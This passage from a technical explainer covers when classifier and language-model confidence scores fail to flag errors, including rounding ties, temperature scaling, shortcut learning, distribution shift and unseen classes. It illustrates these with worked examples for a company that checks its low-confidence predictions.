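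The lost digits can matter a lot. On yes-or-no questions, the Qwen3-4B chat model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of Xie and colleagues' ten groups, but accuracy rose steadily across those nine from 65% to 99.7%. The AUROC was 0.82, and the group accuracies imply that it would drop to about 0.61 if all nine groups were tied at 1.

In this example, the ties would not affect the first tenth of the list. In the correct order, the second tenth has a yield of 35%. If the nine groups were tied, the checker would draw from them at random and the yield would be about 12%.

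### What each remedy can restore

Besides converting the logits to 64 bits, as Jaeger and colleagues recommend, a company can avoid ties by skipping the softmax and ranking by the logits themselves. With two classes, the gap between them gives the same order as exact confidence. With more classes, the equivalent score is the top logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others:

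z₁ − ln(exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)) = ln(c / (1 − c))

For the parcel complaint, this is 3.2 − ln(12.2 + 1.5), or 0.58. The gap between the two highest logits is easier to compute but, like the margin, can give a slightly different order.

These methods only preserve information that the logits still contain. A model running in bfloat16 may round its logits, to the nearest 0.125 for values between 16 and 32. If the company has saved only the confidences, and thousands of them are exactly 1, it will have to run the model again to recover the logits.

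Temperature scaling can make a threshold meaningful again. It works only if the company fits the temperature on messages the model has not trained on, because on the training messages the model's high confidence looks justified. Estienne and colleagues avoid giving up training data permanently with this procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on 70% of the labelled examples.
2. Choose the temperature that gives the lowest loss on the other 30%.
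3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on all the examples.
4. Apply the temperature from step 2 to the new model.

Across their datasets, this gave probabilities at least as good as those from the alternatives they tried, without changing any predictions. More flexible corrections, which also shift the probabilities of individual classes, did no better after fine-tuning. This suggests that the remaining problem was mostly one of scale, which leaves the ranking largely intact.

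Temperature scaling helped much less in Wang and colleagues' tests. On yes-or-no questions, it reduced the calibration error of Llama 3 8B only from 0.095 to 0.077. This small improvement is surprising because a high enough temperature can always lower average confidence to match accuracy, so they may not have found the best temperature. A single temperature may also not suit every kind of message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work in which one temperature failed because different subject areas needed different ones.

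With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of answers by confidence, so it can't fix a poor ranking. With any number of classes, it can't separate a wrong answer from a right one if both have the same logits, or if the computer has already stored both confidences as 1.

Changing the training can in principle also improve the ranking. One common method, label smoothing, lowers the correct class's target below 1. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the targets are 0.933 for the correct class and 0.033 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct class's logit is ln(0.933/0.033), or 3.3, above each of the others, and wider gaps increase it. In Estienne and colleagues' tests, smoothing improved the probabilities but often slightly increased the number of errors, and no single amount was best for every dataset.

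Wang and colleagues apply smoothing only to examples that the model already handles well, which they identify during training by their low loss. On the yes-or-no questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.095 to 0.020 without lowering accuracy, whereas smoothing every example lowered accuracy on the tasks. They assessed confidence under these methods only by calibration error, so a company would have to test whether the ranking improves too.

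Penalizing confident errors is a more direct attempt to reduce the overlap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Yaldiz and colleagues do this during reinforcement learning by moving the model's label probabilities towards an even split whenever it samples a wrong answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model on content moderation, this reduced calibration error from 0.11 to 0.07 at about the same accuracy. On common-sense questions, the 4-billion-parameter model lost almost 3 points of accuracy.

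Yaldiz and colleagues did not measure ranking here either. But in 2022, Vazhentsev and colleagues tested a penalty for giving wrong predictions higher confidence than right ones, and it clearly improved the ranking on one small task. This kind of penalty applies only when the model makes errors in training, and a model that has nearly memorised its training set makes few. It also does not address messages that the model classifies correctly in training by relying on a misleading pattern.

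## Confident errors learned from the training data

A model that sorts film reviews may learn that the word "waste" signals a negative review. It will then label "Not a waste of time" as negative with high confidence. This can happen even if fine-tuning stops at the right moment, because the pattern holds for nearly all the training reviews.

### How a usually reliable word misleads

Suppose the training data has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and "waste" appears in 99 negative reviews and one positive one. A simple classifier can weight each word by the logarithm of the ratio of negative to positive reviews containing it, then add up the weights in a review to get the gap between the negative and positive logits. "Waste" gets a weight of ln 99, or about 4.6, towards negative.

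| Review | Weights | Total | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A waste of time | waste −4.6 | −4.6 | Negative | 0.990 |
| Not a waste of time | not −0.4, waste −4.6 | −5.0 | Negative | 0.993 |
| Slow but touching | slow −1.2, touching +1.5 | +0.3 | Positive | 0.574 |

Someone who checks the least confident predictions first will read the third review, which is hard to label, long before the second, which any reader would understand. The word "not" even makes the model more confident in the wrong answer, because the word on its own is slightly more common in negative reviews.

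A language model takes account of word order, so it could learn that "not a waste" is praise, but this would barely reduce its training loss. A model that guesses has an average loss of 0.69 per review. Using "waste" alone cuts this by 92%, to 0.056, on the 100 reviews that contain the word. Most of the remaining loss comes from the one positive review among them, and a large model can remove that loss by memorising the review.

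In shortcut learning, a model relies on a superficial cue, rather than on what the text means, because the cue predicts the label in training. The survey *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) cites evidence that language models pick up most shortcuts early in training, which can hold back what they learn later.

### Unknown unknowns

In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost called confident errors "unknown unknowns", a phrase borrowed from Donald Rumsfeld. Low-confidence errors are "known unknowns", since the model's score gives a warning. Attenberg and colleagues point out that checking the least certain predictions finds the known unknowns and steers checkers away from the unknown unknowns.

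In one study, researchers paid people to find web pages that fooled classifiers for hate speech and adult content. In a quarter of the errors they found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. The payment rose with the classifier's confidence, so this fraction may not hold for all of its errors.

The errors also followed patterns. A new classifier trained on some of the pages people had found did fairly well on the rest, which would be unlikely if the errors were isolated. It did poorly on errors from an ordinary check that favoured low-confidence pages, so the two searches had apparently found different kinds of mistake.

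*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives a simple example of how such a pattern arises. Suppose a model learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Whiskers and nose shape would help, but colour alone separates the two classes perfectly in these photographs. Given a photograph of a white dog, the model confidently predicts "cat". It will do the same for other white dogs, so the errors cluster together, and finding one can help a checker find more.

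A model can learn that "waste" is misleading about 1% of the time because the training reviews include an exception. The training photographs contain no white dogs, so a model trained on them has no way to learn how often colour is misleading.

### More errors than confidence predicts

A confident error doesn't always mean that something is wrong with the model. Even with perfect calibration, about 50 of 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.95 should be wrong, give or take 7, and finding that many errors only confirms that the confidence was accurate.

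Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, criticise earlier work for ignoring this. Researchers had typically counted every error above a threshold of 0.65 as an unknown unknown, although a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 35% of its predictions at that level. Maurer and Bennette instead divide the number of errors found by the number that the confidences predict:

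errors found / Σ (1 − c)

where the sum runs over all the checked predictions. They call this the standardized discovery ratio. If the 1,000 predictions contain 150 errors, the ratio is 3, and 100 of the errors are in excess of what confidence predicts.

In the company's two-level pool, the 9,000 messages with a confidence of 0.956 contain 400 errors, as many as expected. But some group of these messages could still have far more errors than its confidence implies. Suppose 300 of the messages are like "The courier cancelled my delivery, when will it come?", and the model wrongly labels 200 of those as requests to cancel.

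| Messages with confidence 0.956 | Number | Expected errors | Actual errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that mention a cancelled delivery | 300 | 13 | 200 | 15 |
| All others | 8,700 | 387 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Total | 9,000 | 400 | 400 | 1 |

Calibration at this confidence looks perfect, yet the model is wrong on two thirds of the 300 messages about cancelled deliveries. Staff would find more errors per message by reading these than by reading the 500 least confident ones, where the model is wrong on 40%. They can't find these 300 by sorting by confidence, because 8,700 other messages have the same score.

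Biased training data can produce excess errors at lower confidence as well as at the highest. Maurer and Bennette examined four classifiers with gaps in their training data. Three used single words as features, as in the film-review example. Two of the four were trained on sentences with part of one class removed. They were most overconfident at fairly low confidence, where an ordinary check might catch the errors. The other two were most overconfident near the top of the range. One was trained on electronics reviews and applied to book reviews, and the other was trained to recognise cats without seeing any black ones.

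### Shortcuts in language models

The best-known example in language models comes from natural language inference. "The lawyer was thanked by the client" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the client", but every word of the second sentence appears in the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models treated such overlap as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. They built a test set called HANS from pairs on which this rule and two similar ones fail.

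The *Learning Shortcuts* survey reports that BERT and other models trained on the standard MNLI data were about 10% accurate on these pairs. Random guessing would have done better, so the cue seems to have been leading the models to the wrong answer.

These figures measure accuracy, not confidence. But Bihani and Rayz also cite work in which models were overconfident on inputs with a shortcut cue, whether or not the cue pointed to the right answer. BERT is now an old and weak model, so its HANS results alone are weak evidence about current models.

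#### Good calibration can hide shortcuts

A later study, *The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024), fine-tuned BERT and four similar models on eight classification tasks. It identified the three words or word parts that contributed most to each prediction, and counted the prediction as based on a shortcut if any of them was strongly associated with the predicted label in the data.

For news articles, this was true of 92 to 97% of predictions, yet the calibration error was only 0.01. The models were correct about 95% of the time, so the shortcuts usually worked. In one failure, a model classified an article about the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" as business instead of world news.

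So a low calibration error can't rule out heavy use of shortcuts. But the definition of a shortcut is broad enough to include "awesome" in a positive review, although that word is good evidence. The 92 to 97% therefore includes many predictions that a person might make for the same reason.

Bihani and Rayz also conclude that better-calibrated models rely more on shortcuts, but their evidence for this is weak. On a question-sorting task, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut predictions and by far the worst calibration.

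Some of their calibration figures also look wrong. For two-class film reviews, they report calibration errors of 0.44 to 0.47 for models whose F1 scores imply accuracy above 90%. Errors that large would require an average confidence of only about 0.6 on correct answers, which is very unusual for a fine-tuned model. They may have compared accuracy with the probability of one fixed class instead of the predicted class.

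#### Confident errors on Japanese sentences

Newer models still make confident errors of this kind. In *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*, Mikami and Yanaka (2026) tested models on 5,737 inference problems about Japanese focus particles such as *mo* ("also") and *shika* ("only"). They used general instruction-following models without fine-tuning them on the task, and measured confidence from the logits for "yes", "no" and "unknown".

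The models were usually less confident when they were wrong. But two kinds of problem accounted for more than 60% of the errors with confidence above 0.95, and for more than 90% in two of the three models for which such errors were counted.

One kind involves presupposition, information that a speaker takes for granted. "Taro might have come too" presupposes that someone else came, whether or not Taro did. The other kind involves sentences that look alike but differ in meaning. *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "Only Taro came", while *Taro-wa ko-nakatta* means "Taro did not come".

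| Model | Accuracy, all problems | Accuracy, presupposition | Errors above 0.95 | Share from the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallow-3.1-8B | 72% | 60% | 262 | over 60% |
| Swallow-3.1-70B | 70% | 26% | 96 | over 90% |
| LLM-jp-4-8B | 83% | 34% | 214 | over 90% |

The shares in the last column are less striking given that these problems also cause many of the less confident errors. Presupposition problems are 18% of the dataset, but the accuracies imply that they account for roughly 70% of all errors by LLM-jp and 46% of those by the larger Swallow model.

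Confident errors were also a larger share of all errors for LLM-jp, the most accurate model. About 22% of its errors had a confidence above 0.95, compared with about 6% for the larger Swallow model. A company that chose LLM-jp would have fewer errors to find, but a threshold of 0.95 would miss a larger share of them.

The models had no training on this task, so a misleading pattern in a fine-tuning set can't explain these errors. Mikami and Yanaka suggest that the models don't properly understand presupposition and rely too much on surface similarity. In the models' internal representations, a Japanese sentence that uses *shika* to mean "only Taro came" was closer to "Taro did not come" than to another Japanese sentence meaning "only Taro came". The company's classifier could inherit similar weaknesses from the model it starts with, even if its own training messages are well chosen.

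### Groups for which the shortcut fails

A confidence threshold can work well on average but help little on inputs where a shortcut fails. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets with known shortcuts. They grouped the data by true label and by whether the misleading cue was present. In MNLI, for example, the cue was a negation word.

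For BERT on MNLI, raising the confidence threshold until half of all predictions fell below it reduced the error rate among the remaining predictions. The rate fell by less than a third in the worst group, from 35% to 25%, but by more than three quarters in the second worst, from 23% to 5%. If half of each group's predictions had stayed above the threshold, checking the rest would have found 64% of the errors in the worst group and 89% in the second worst.

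When a model had to recognise hair colour in photographs of faces, with gender as the misleading cue, a higher threshold lowered accuracy in the worst group. Within that group, the model was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident. When the task was to detect toxicity in online comments, with a mention of Christianity as the misleading cue, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. Confidence averaged over dropout runs gave similar results.

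Jones and colleagues base their explanation on a signed confidence score, positive for right predictions and negative for wrong ones. The score is in log-odds, so it is 0 when a two-class model is undecided. If the scores follow a bell curve, a higher confidence threshold always raises accuracy in a group where the model is right more than half the time, and always lowers it in a group where the model is right less than half the time.

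Suppose the scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, and staff check every prediction within one standard deviation of 0.

| | Shortcut usually works | Shortcut usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before checking | 90% | 30% |
| Share of predictions checked | 38% | 62% |
| Recall | 89% | 55% |
| Accuracy of unchecked predictions | 98% | 17% |
| Lift within the group | 2.3 | 0.9 |

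In the second group, checking the least confident predictions finds fewer errors than checking the same number at random. If that group is small, the overall lift will still look good. The company would notice the problem only if it measured recall separately for, say, messages about cancelled deliveries.

#### Changing the training

Jones and colleagues also trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss. These models had similar accuracy across groups, and raising the confidence threshold then helped the worst group on every dataset. But the method requires someone to identify the groups and label them in the training data.

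In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024), people or a larger language model examined confident errors, described what might have caused them, and wrote new training examples to match those descriptions. The new examples amounted to 2% of the original training set.

On three tasks with fine-tuned BERT and Llama 2 7B, this reduced the number of confident errors by 16% on average when people wrote the examples and by 22% when GPT-3.5 did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Simply correcting the labels of known errors and retraining on them reduced confident errors by 11% for BERT and 7% for Llama 2.

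Lippmann and colleagues counted errors with confidence above 0.65 on texts they had altered to fool the models. Weiss and Tonella noted that such attacks often produce errors close to the decision boundary, so it is unclear how much the method would reduce errors with confidence above 0.95 on ordinary messages.

### Confident errors can be stable

A company could find fragile confident errors by changing each message slightly and looking for predictions that change, but this wouldn't work for "Not a waste of time". Replacing "time" with "money" leaves the total at −5.0. Deleting "waste" reduces the confidence from 0.993 to 0.60, but deleting it from "A waste of time", which the model classified correctly, reduces the confidence further, to 0.50. Both predictions depend on that one word, so the test doesn't show which of them is wrong.

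*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) uses "stable miscalibration" to mean confident errors that persist under small changes. To look for such errors, Okutomi asked GPT-4.1-mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions and had it state its confidence. The experiment then used 40 questions the model answered correctly and 40 it answered incorrectly, all with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

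Okutomi ran these questions through three other models, added small random changes to the numbers that represent the input, and measured how far each model's internal state moved. If confident errors were fragile, the internal states should have moved farther on the wrongly answered questions.

| Model | Movement, right answers | Movement, wrong answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
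| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 | 0.30 (−0.65 to 1.28) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | 0.29 (−0.70 to 1.22) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.32) |

None of the models showed a clear difference. But "right" and "wrong" here refer to GPT-4.1-mini's answers, and the other models may have answered differently. The experiment therefore tests only whether questions that one model confidently gets wrong make other models less stable, not whether a model's own confident errors are fragile. It also measures movement inside the model, not whether the answer changes.

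Even for that narrower question, the samples are too small to rule out a weak but useful signal. If the movements are normally distributed, Llama's difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 for separating the two sets of questions, but the upper end of the interval corresponds to about 0.65.

Mikami and Yanaka give more direct evidence that errors can be stable. They wrote several versions of each problem with different nouns and verbs but the same logic. On presupposition problems, LLM-jp gave the same answer to both versions in about 92% of pairs but was right only 34% of the time, so most of the matching answers must have been wrong. The figures cover errors at every level of confidence, but they suggest that rewording a message and looking for a different answer would miss many mistakes of this kind.

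## Inputs unlike the fine-tuning data

A classifier's confidence compares only the classes in its training data, so a message that belongs to none of them can still get a probability near 1. These errors appear under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives differ from those in its training data.

Suppose the company's model receives these two messages, the second of which has nothing to do with billing, delivery or cancellation.

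| Message | Billing logit | Delivery logit | Cancellation logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You charged me twice | 9.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.997 |
| How do I reset my password? | 1.0 | −5.0 | −6.0 | 0.997 |

All three logits are 8 lower for the password message, but the gaps between them are the same, so the softmax gives the same confidence. Low logits aren't a reliable sign of an unfamiliar message either. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't force unfamiliar messages to have low logits.

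Even if a model had low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, its confidence score wouldn't distinguish them from ambiguous ones. In an example from *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (Hu and Khan, 2021), a well-calibrated classifier for restaurant reviews would give 0.5 both to a review that calls a restaurant bad but its food acceptable, and to the sentence "Deep learning is data hungry". The review contains conflicting evidence, while the sentence contains none. Hu and Khan's model instead outputs an amount of evidence for each class. With K classes, they measure the lack of evidence as K / (K + total evidence). With two classes, this is 0.02 for a review with 49 units of evidence on each side and 1 for a sentence with none. The model has to learn from examples of unrelated text to output little evidence for such sentences.

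Hu and Khan also cite a proof by Hein and colleagues that a common type of neural network can become arbitrarily confident far from its training data. Far enough out, the logits grow in proportion to the distance, and so do the gaps between them, which pushes confidence towards 1. Nobody can make a text message ten times larger in this sense, and most language models rescale their internal vectors, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. How confidence responds in practice depends on what is unfamiliar:

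- When known classes appear in a new style or domain, confidence usually drops, but often by less than accuracy, and its order can become much less reliable.
- When a class was absent from training, confidence often stays high, especially if the new class resembles the old ones.
- When an input lacks information needed for the answer, confidence can stay high and lose nearly all of its order.

### Familiar classes in a new style or domain

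In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks and tested them on data from other sources. These are the results for BERT.

| Task | Training source → new source | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | SNLI → MNLI | 90% → 74% | 0.025 → 0.070 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | Quora → Twitter | 90% → 88% | 0.027 → 0.085 |
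| Which of four endings fits? | SWAG → HellaSwag | 79% → 34% | 0.025 → 0.126 |

Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, so it was at most 47% on HellaSwag and at least 77% on SWAG. Confidence therefore dropped by at least 30 points, while accuracy dropped by 45. HellaSwag is an extreme test because its examples exploit weaknesses of pretrained models. On the Twitter data, accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error tripled.

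These figures don't show whether the ranking held up. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) studied the ranking in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, using a BERT model that answers questions by selecting words from a passage. They trained it on the SQuAD dataset and tested it on five others. Its accuracy was 81% on SQuAD and between 18% and 48% on the others. At a confidence of 0.6, about 80% of its answers were right on SQuAD, compared with about 45% on the other datasets.

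This puts familiar and unfamiliar questions in the wrong order when they are ranked together by confidence. When half the questions came from SQuAD and half from a new dataset, a system that used confidence to choose which questions to answer could answer 48% of them at 80% accuracy. A perfect ranking would have allowed 75%. Kamath and colleagues trained a small second model to predict errors from the five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer. Its training data included questions from a third dataset, also unfamiliar to the system, and it raised the share answered to 56%. It had almost no advantage over confidence when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, which suggests that it mainly improved how the two kinds were ranked against each other.

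The company would have this problem if it began to receive social media posts alongside messages from its web form. A post with a confidence of 0.75 might be more likely to be wrong than a form message with 0.60. The company could sort the two channels separately and use a small labelled sample from each to decide how many messages to check in each.

Scores that need more computation may not help within a single new source. Varshney and colleagues tested each unfamiliar dataset separately and found that the average improvement over plain confidence, only 0.28 for dropout on familiar inference data, fell to 0.08. On datasets designed to fool models, every alternative did worse than plain confidence. But when Kamath and colleagues mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions, averaging over dropout runs raised the share of questions answered from 48% to 57%. Dropout may lower confidence more on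 unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, which would help only when a list contains both.

#### Newer tests

Confidence can also become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones within a single new source. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained BERT and a small generative model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to find the names of people, organisations and places in US company filings. They tested both models on financial news and on tweets about general topics. The table shows the AUROC for detecting wrong names.

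| Score | Filings | Financial news | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, confidence | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen, probability of the whole output | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Qwen, probability of the name only | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, agreement among five samples | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

BERT's calibration error was slightly lower on news and tweets (0.07) than on filings (0.10), so its average confidence must have dropped along with its accuracy. However, the differences in confidence between names were of little use for identifying the wrong ones.

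Qwen wrote its answers in a fixed format with many brackets and field names. It gave those tokens probabilities near 1 whatever the text was about, so a confidence score for the whole answer hid low probabilities on the names it took from the text. A company that uses a generative model can avoid this problem by scoring only the label.

Qwen made at least one error in about 95% of the tweet sentences, so no ordering could have a lift above about 1.05. Zheng and colleagues suggest first detecting such extreme shifts and sending the whole batch to people, but they didn't build a detector. Their models were small and had only about 1,000 training sentences. A single run with a model three times the size showed a broadly similar pattern, but larger models may cope better.

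Image classifiers have the same weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested one on cancer images from a different hospital and found that such models become "over-confidently wrong" as their inputs differ more from the training data.

### Classes absent from training

If a message belongs to a class the model never learned, any label the model chooses is wrong. In *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on 15 of 20 newsgroups and tested it on posts from the other five. They also fine-tuned it on all 20 and tested it on film reviews. They did the same with two other datasets.

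To score the results, they flagged every input below a confidence threshold as unfamiliar and calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They repeated this for 50 thresholds up to 0.5 and averaged the scores. The maximum score is 100.

| Training data | Held-out classes from the same source | Inputs from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 2.7 | 21.7 (film reviews) |
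| Scientific articles | 23.1 | 49.8 (news) |
| Yahoo questions | 8.4 | 13.9 (Yelp reviews) |

Held-out classes were harder to detect in all three cases. This is a problem for the company because a new kind of request will probably resemble its existing ones. For example, a password question shares words such as "account" and "email" with many billing questions.

According to these scores, low confidence thresholds miss most unseen newsgroup posts. The ranking by confidence may still be good, so checking a fixed number of the least confident predictions could work.

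As a remedy, Kong and colleagues add artificial training examples, made by pushing the internal vectors of real examples away from the rest of the data. They train the model to give every class the same probability on these artificial examples. With this and a second change to the training, the score rose from 21.7 to 63.9 for film reviews, but only from 2.7 to 9.7 for the held-out newsgroups.

#### Adding an "other" class

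A company can also collect out-of-scope messages and train the model to label them "other". Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested this on CLINC150, a collection of user requests with 150 intents. RoBERTa correctly labelled 96% of the 4,500 in-scope requests but only 58% of the 1,000 out-of-scope ones. It made about 180 errors on the first group and 419 on the second, so 70% of its errors were out-of-scope requests labelled as one of the 150 intents.

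Claude Haiku 4.5, given the list of intents in its prompt and no task training, caught 86% of the out-of-scope requests. It was less accurate than RoBERTa on in-scope requests, at 89%, so replacing RoBERTa with it would not clearly help. But it could be a useful second check. The reported scores imply that Haiku wrongly called about 160 in-scope requests out of scope and caught at least 275 of the out-of-scope requests that RoBERTa missed. Staff could therefore read every request that RoBERTa gave an ordinary label but Haiku called out of scope, and at least 60% of those labels would be wrong. At the reported price, Haiku would cost about $2.50 per 10,000 messages.

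Rodrigues and Vas don't report confidence scores, so it isn't clear how many of the 419 errors a low-confidence check would have found.

#### A higher yield with more errors left

A new class can make low-confidence checking look more successful even though it misses more errors. Suppose 1,000 of the company's 10,000 messages are now about passwords, and the model gives 400 of them a confidence of 0.60 and the other 600 a confidence of 0.956. The model handles the remaining 9,000 messages as before.

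| | Before | With password messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages at 0.60 | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Yield at 0.60 | 40% | 58% |
| Error rate at 0.956 | 4.4% | 11% |
| Recall of 500 checks | 25% | 17% |

The checks would at least reveal the new topic. About 150 of the 500 messages staff read would be about passwords, and staff could search for "password" to find most of the others. If the model gave all the password messages high confidence, staff would see none of them.

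### Inputs that lack needed information

Suppose the company launches an express delivery option called Plus after fine-tuning its model. "Please cancel my Plus" is then a request about delivery, but the model labels it as a cancellation. The message is short, clear and similar to many in the training data, so nothing in it would lower the model's confidence. A person who reads only the message may make the same mistake, so the checker also needs to know what Plus is.

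Kamath and colleagues found an early sign of this problem when they used low confidence to detect questions that the accompanying passage didn't answer. Their model had been trained only on answerable questions. Even with the best threshold, this method handled only 53% of a mixed set correctly, compared with 49% for a baseline that treated every question the same way.

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) tested current models on words with special meanings. One contract defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra wrongly answered that the distributor must report the use of a similar name that isn't on the list, but answered correctly when it was given the definition.

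For a more controlled test, they invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Without the definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was wrong on 44% of questions about redefined common words and 15% of questions about words that kept their usual meaning. The table gives AUROCs for how well three signals ranked its errors on 456 questions.

| Signal | Redefined words | Invented words | Usual meanings | All |
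|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among ten sampled answers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Stated confidence | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Softmax probability from Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.69 |

The overall figures near 0.62 come from votes and stated confidence. A third figure of 0.62, for the entropy of the votes, uses the same ten samples. The softmax probabilities come from a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, which answered the same questions, so Wu and Xiao didn't test how well DeepSeek's own softmax probabilities rank its errors. On redefined words, all three signals were close to chance.

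The figures for votes may be too low. DeepSeek first answered each of 761 questions once, choosing the most probable token at each step, and then gave ten sampled answers to each. It got 229 of the initial answers wrong. It repeated 93 of these errors in all ten samples, but for 61 others, all ten samples were right. This should happen less than once in a thousand times if the initial answer really was the model's most probable one, so the two sets of answers were probably produced under different conditions. Agreement among the samples makes those 61 wrong answers look reliable, although comparing them with the samples would have exposed the errors.

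#### When the definition is supplied

Only the confidence score from Jev, a decision model, was also tested with definitions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, the company TypeSafe AI announced Jev in September 2026 and trains it to make calibrated decisions.

| Questions | AUROC without definition | AUROC with definition | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented vocabularies | 0.64 | 0.82 | 42% → 5% |
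| Online communities | 0.66 | 0.79 | 42% → 21% |
| Contracts | 0.64 | 0.87 | 32% → 11% |

The ranking was much better with definitions, but the definitions also changed which questions Jev got wrong, so the remaining errors may have been easier to detect. Jev's score may be closely related to its top probability, since Delaunay found that the confidence field of similar open models was a fixed rescaling of their top probability. It is unknown whether votes or stated confidence would improve as much.

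A model's confidence sometimes falls when information is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the video frames given to a model from 18 to 6. At the same abstention setting, the share of questions answered fell from 88% to 79%, and the error rate among those answers stayed at 18%. The paper calls this response too weak for a two-thirds loss of evidence, but the steady error rate suggests it was about right, since the missing frames may not have mattered for most questions. Missing frames may also leave visible gaps in a scene, unlike a missing definition, which leaves a clause looking complete.

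### Why old thresholds stop working

A company chooses a confidence threshold because predictions above it were accurate enough on old data. The threshold flags too few predictions if those with the same confidence are now wrong more often, and too many if confidence has dropped on messages the model still labels correctly.

A confidence threshold can flag too few predictions, as BERT's results on sentence endings show. Desai and Durrett found that the best temperature was 0.99 on SWAG, so the model's confidence hardly needed correcting, but 3.61 on HellaSwag. If the model gives one of the four endings a probability of 0.90 and splits the rest evenly, a temperature of 3.61 lowers its confidence to 0.45. A threshold of 0.80 on the uncorrected confidence would accept this prediction on either dataset, although on HellaSwag such predictions are probably right only about half the time.

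Training with label smoothing reduced RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSwag from 0.119 to 0.021, but raised it on SWAG, the fine-tuning data, from 0.018 to 0.088. Improving calibration on a new source may therefore worsen it on the original one.

Suppose the company redesigns its web form and customers write shorter messages. If 4,000 of 10,000 messages fall below the confidence threshold but only 10% of those are wrong, staff would spend 67 hours reading them and find 400 errors. A budget would limit the hours but wouldn't control how many errors remain.

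Recent tests with language models show that thresholds often transfer badly, though some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and applied them to the science questions in ARC. For the Qwen and Gemma models, the MMLU-Pro threshold accepted no answers. The paper also reports that thresholds failed to transfer between two sets of trivia-style questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. But even thresholds set only on examples from the new dataset accepted nothing, so transfer alone can't explain that failure.

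*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested rules that accept answers only if old data support an error rate of at most 5%. On unfamiliar inputs, they accepted none of the answers from Qwen3-0.6B and 1.4% of those from Qwen3-4B. The strict target was probably a large part of the reason for these low acceptance rates, since one of the rules also rejected every familiar input in five of six runs. At a 10% target, thresholds could instead flag too few answers. Setting the threshold on familiar data alone instead of a mixture raised the number of tests that exceeded the target from three to six for the 4B model, but lowered it from five to four for the smaller model.

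Thresholds can also transfer well between similar tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds on one collection of long factual answers, LongFact, and tested them on another, FactScore. Averaged across models, error rates stayed roughly near their targets, but the trade-off between risk and coverage was worse than on the original data.

The company can track the share of messages below its threshold without labeling any messages, and a sudden jump is a good reason to label some new ones and choose the threshold again. A stable share is much weaker evidence that nothing has changed. In the password example, the share rises only from 10% to 13%, while the error rate above the threshold more than doubles.

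## Ambiguous inputs and wrong reference labels

Checking a prediction normally means comparing it with a label a person chose. This works less well when people disagree about the right label or when the person makes a mistake. Disagreement mainly affects the low-confidence end of the list, where staff may use a check on a message that has no single right answer. Label mistakes matter most at the high-confidence end, where the model makes so few errors that most apparent errors may be labeling mistakes.

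### Hard cases that reveal no fault in the model

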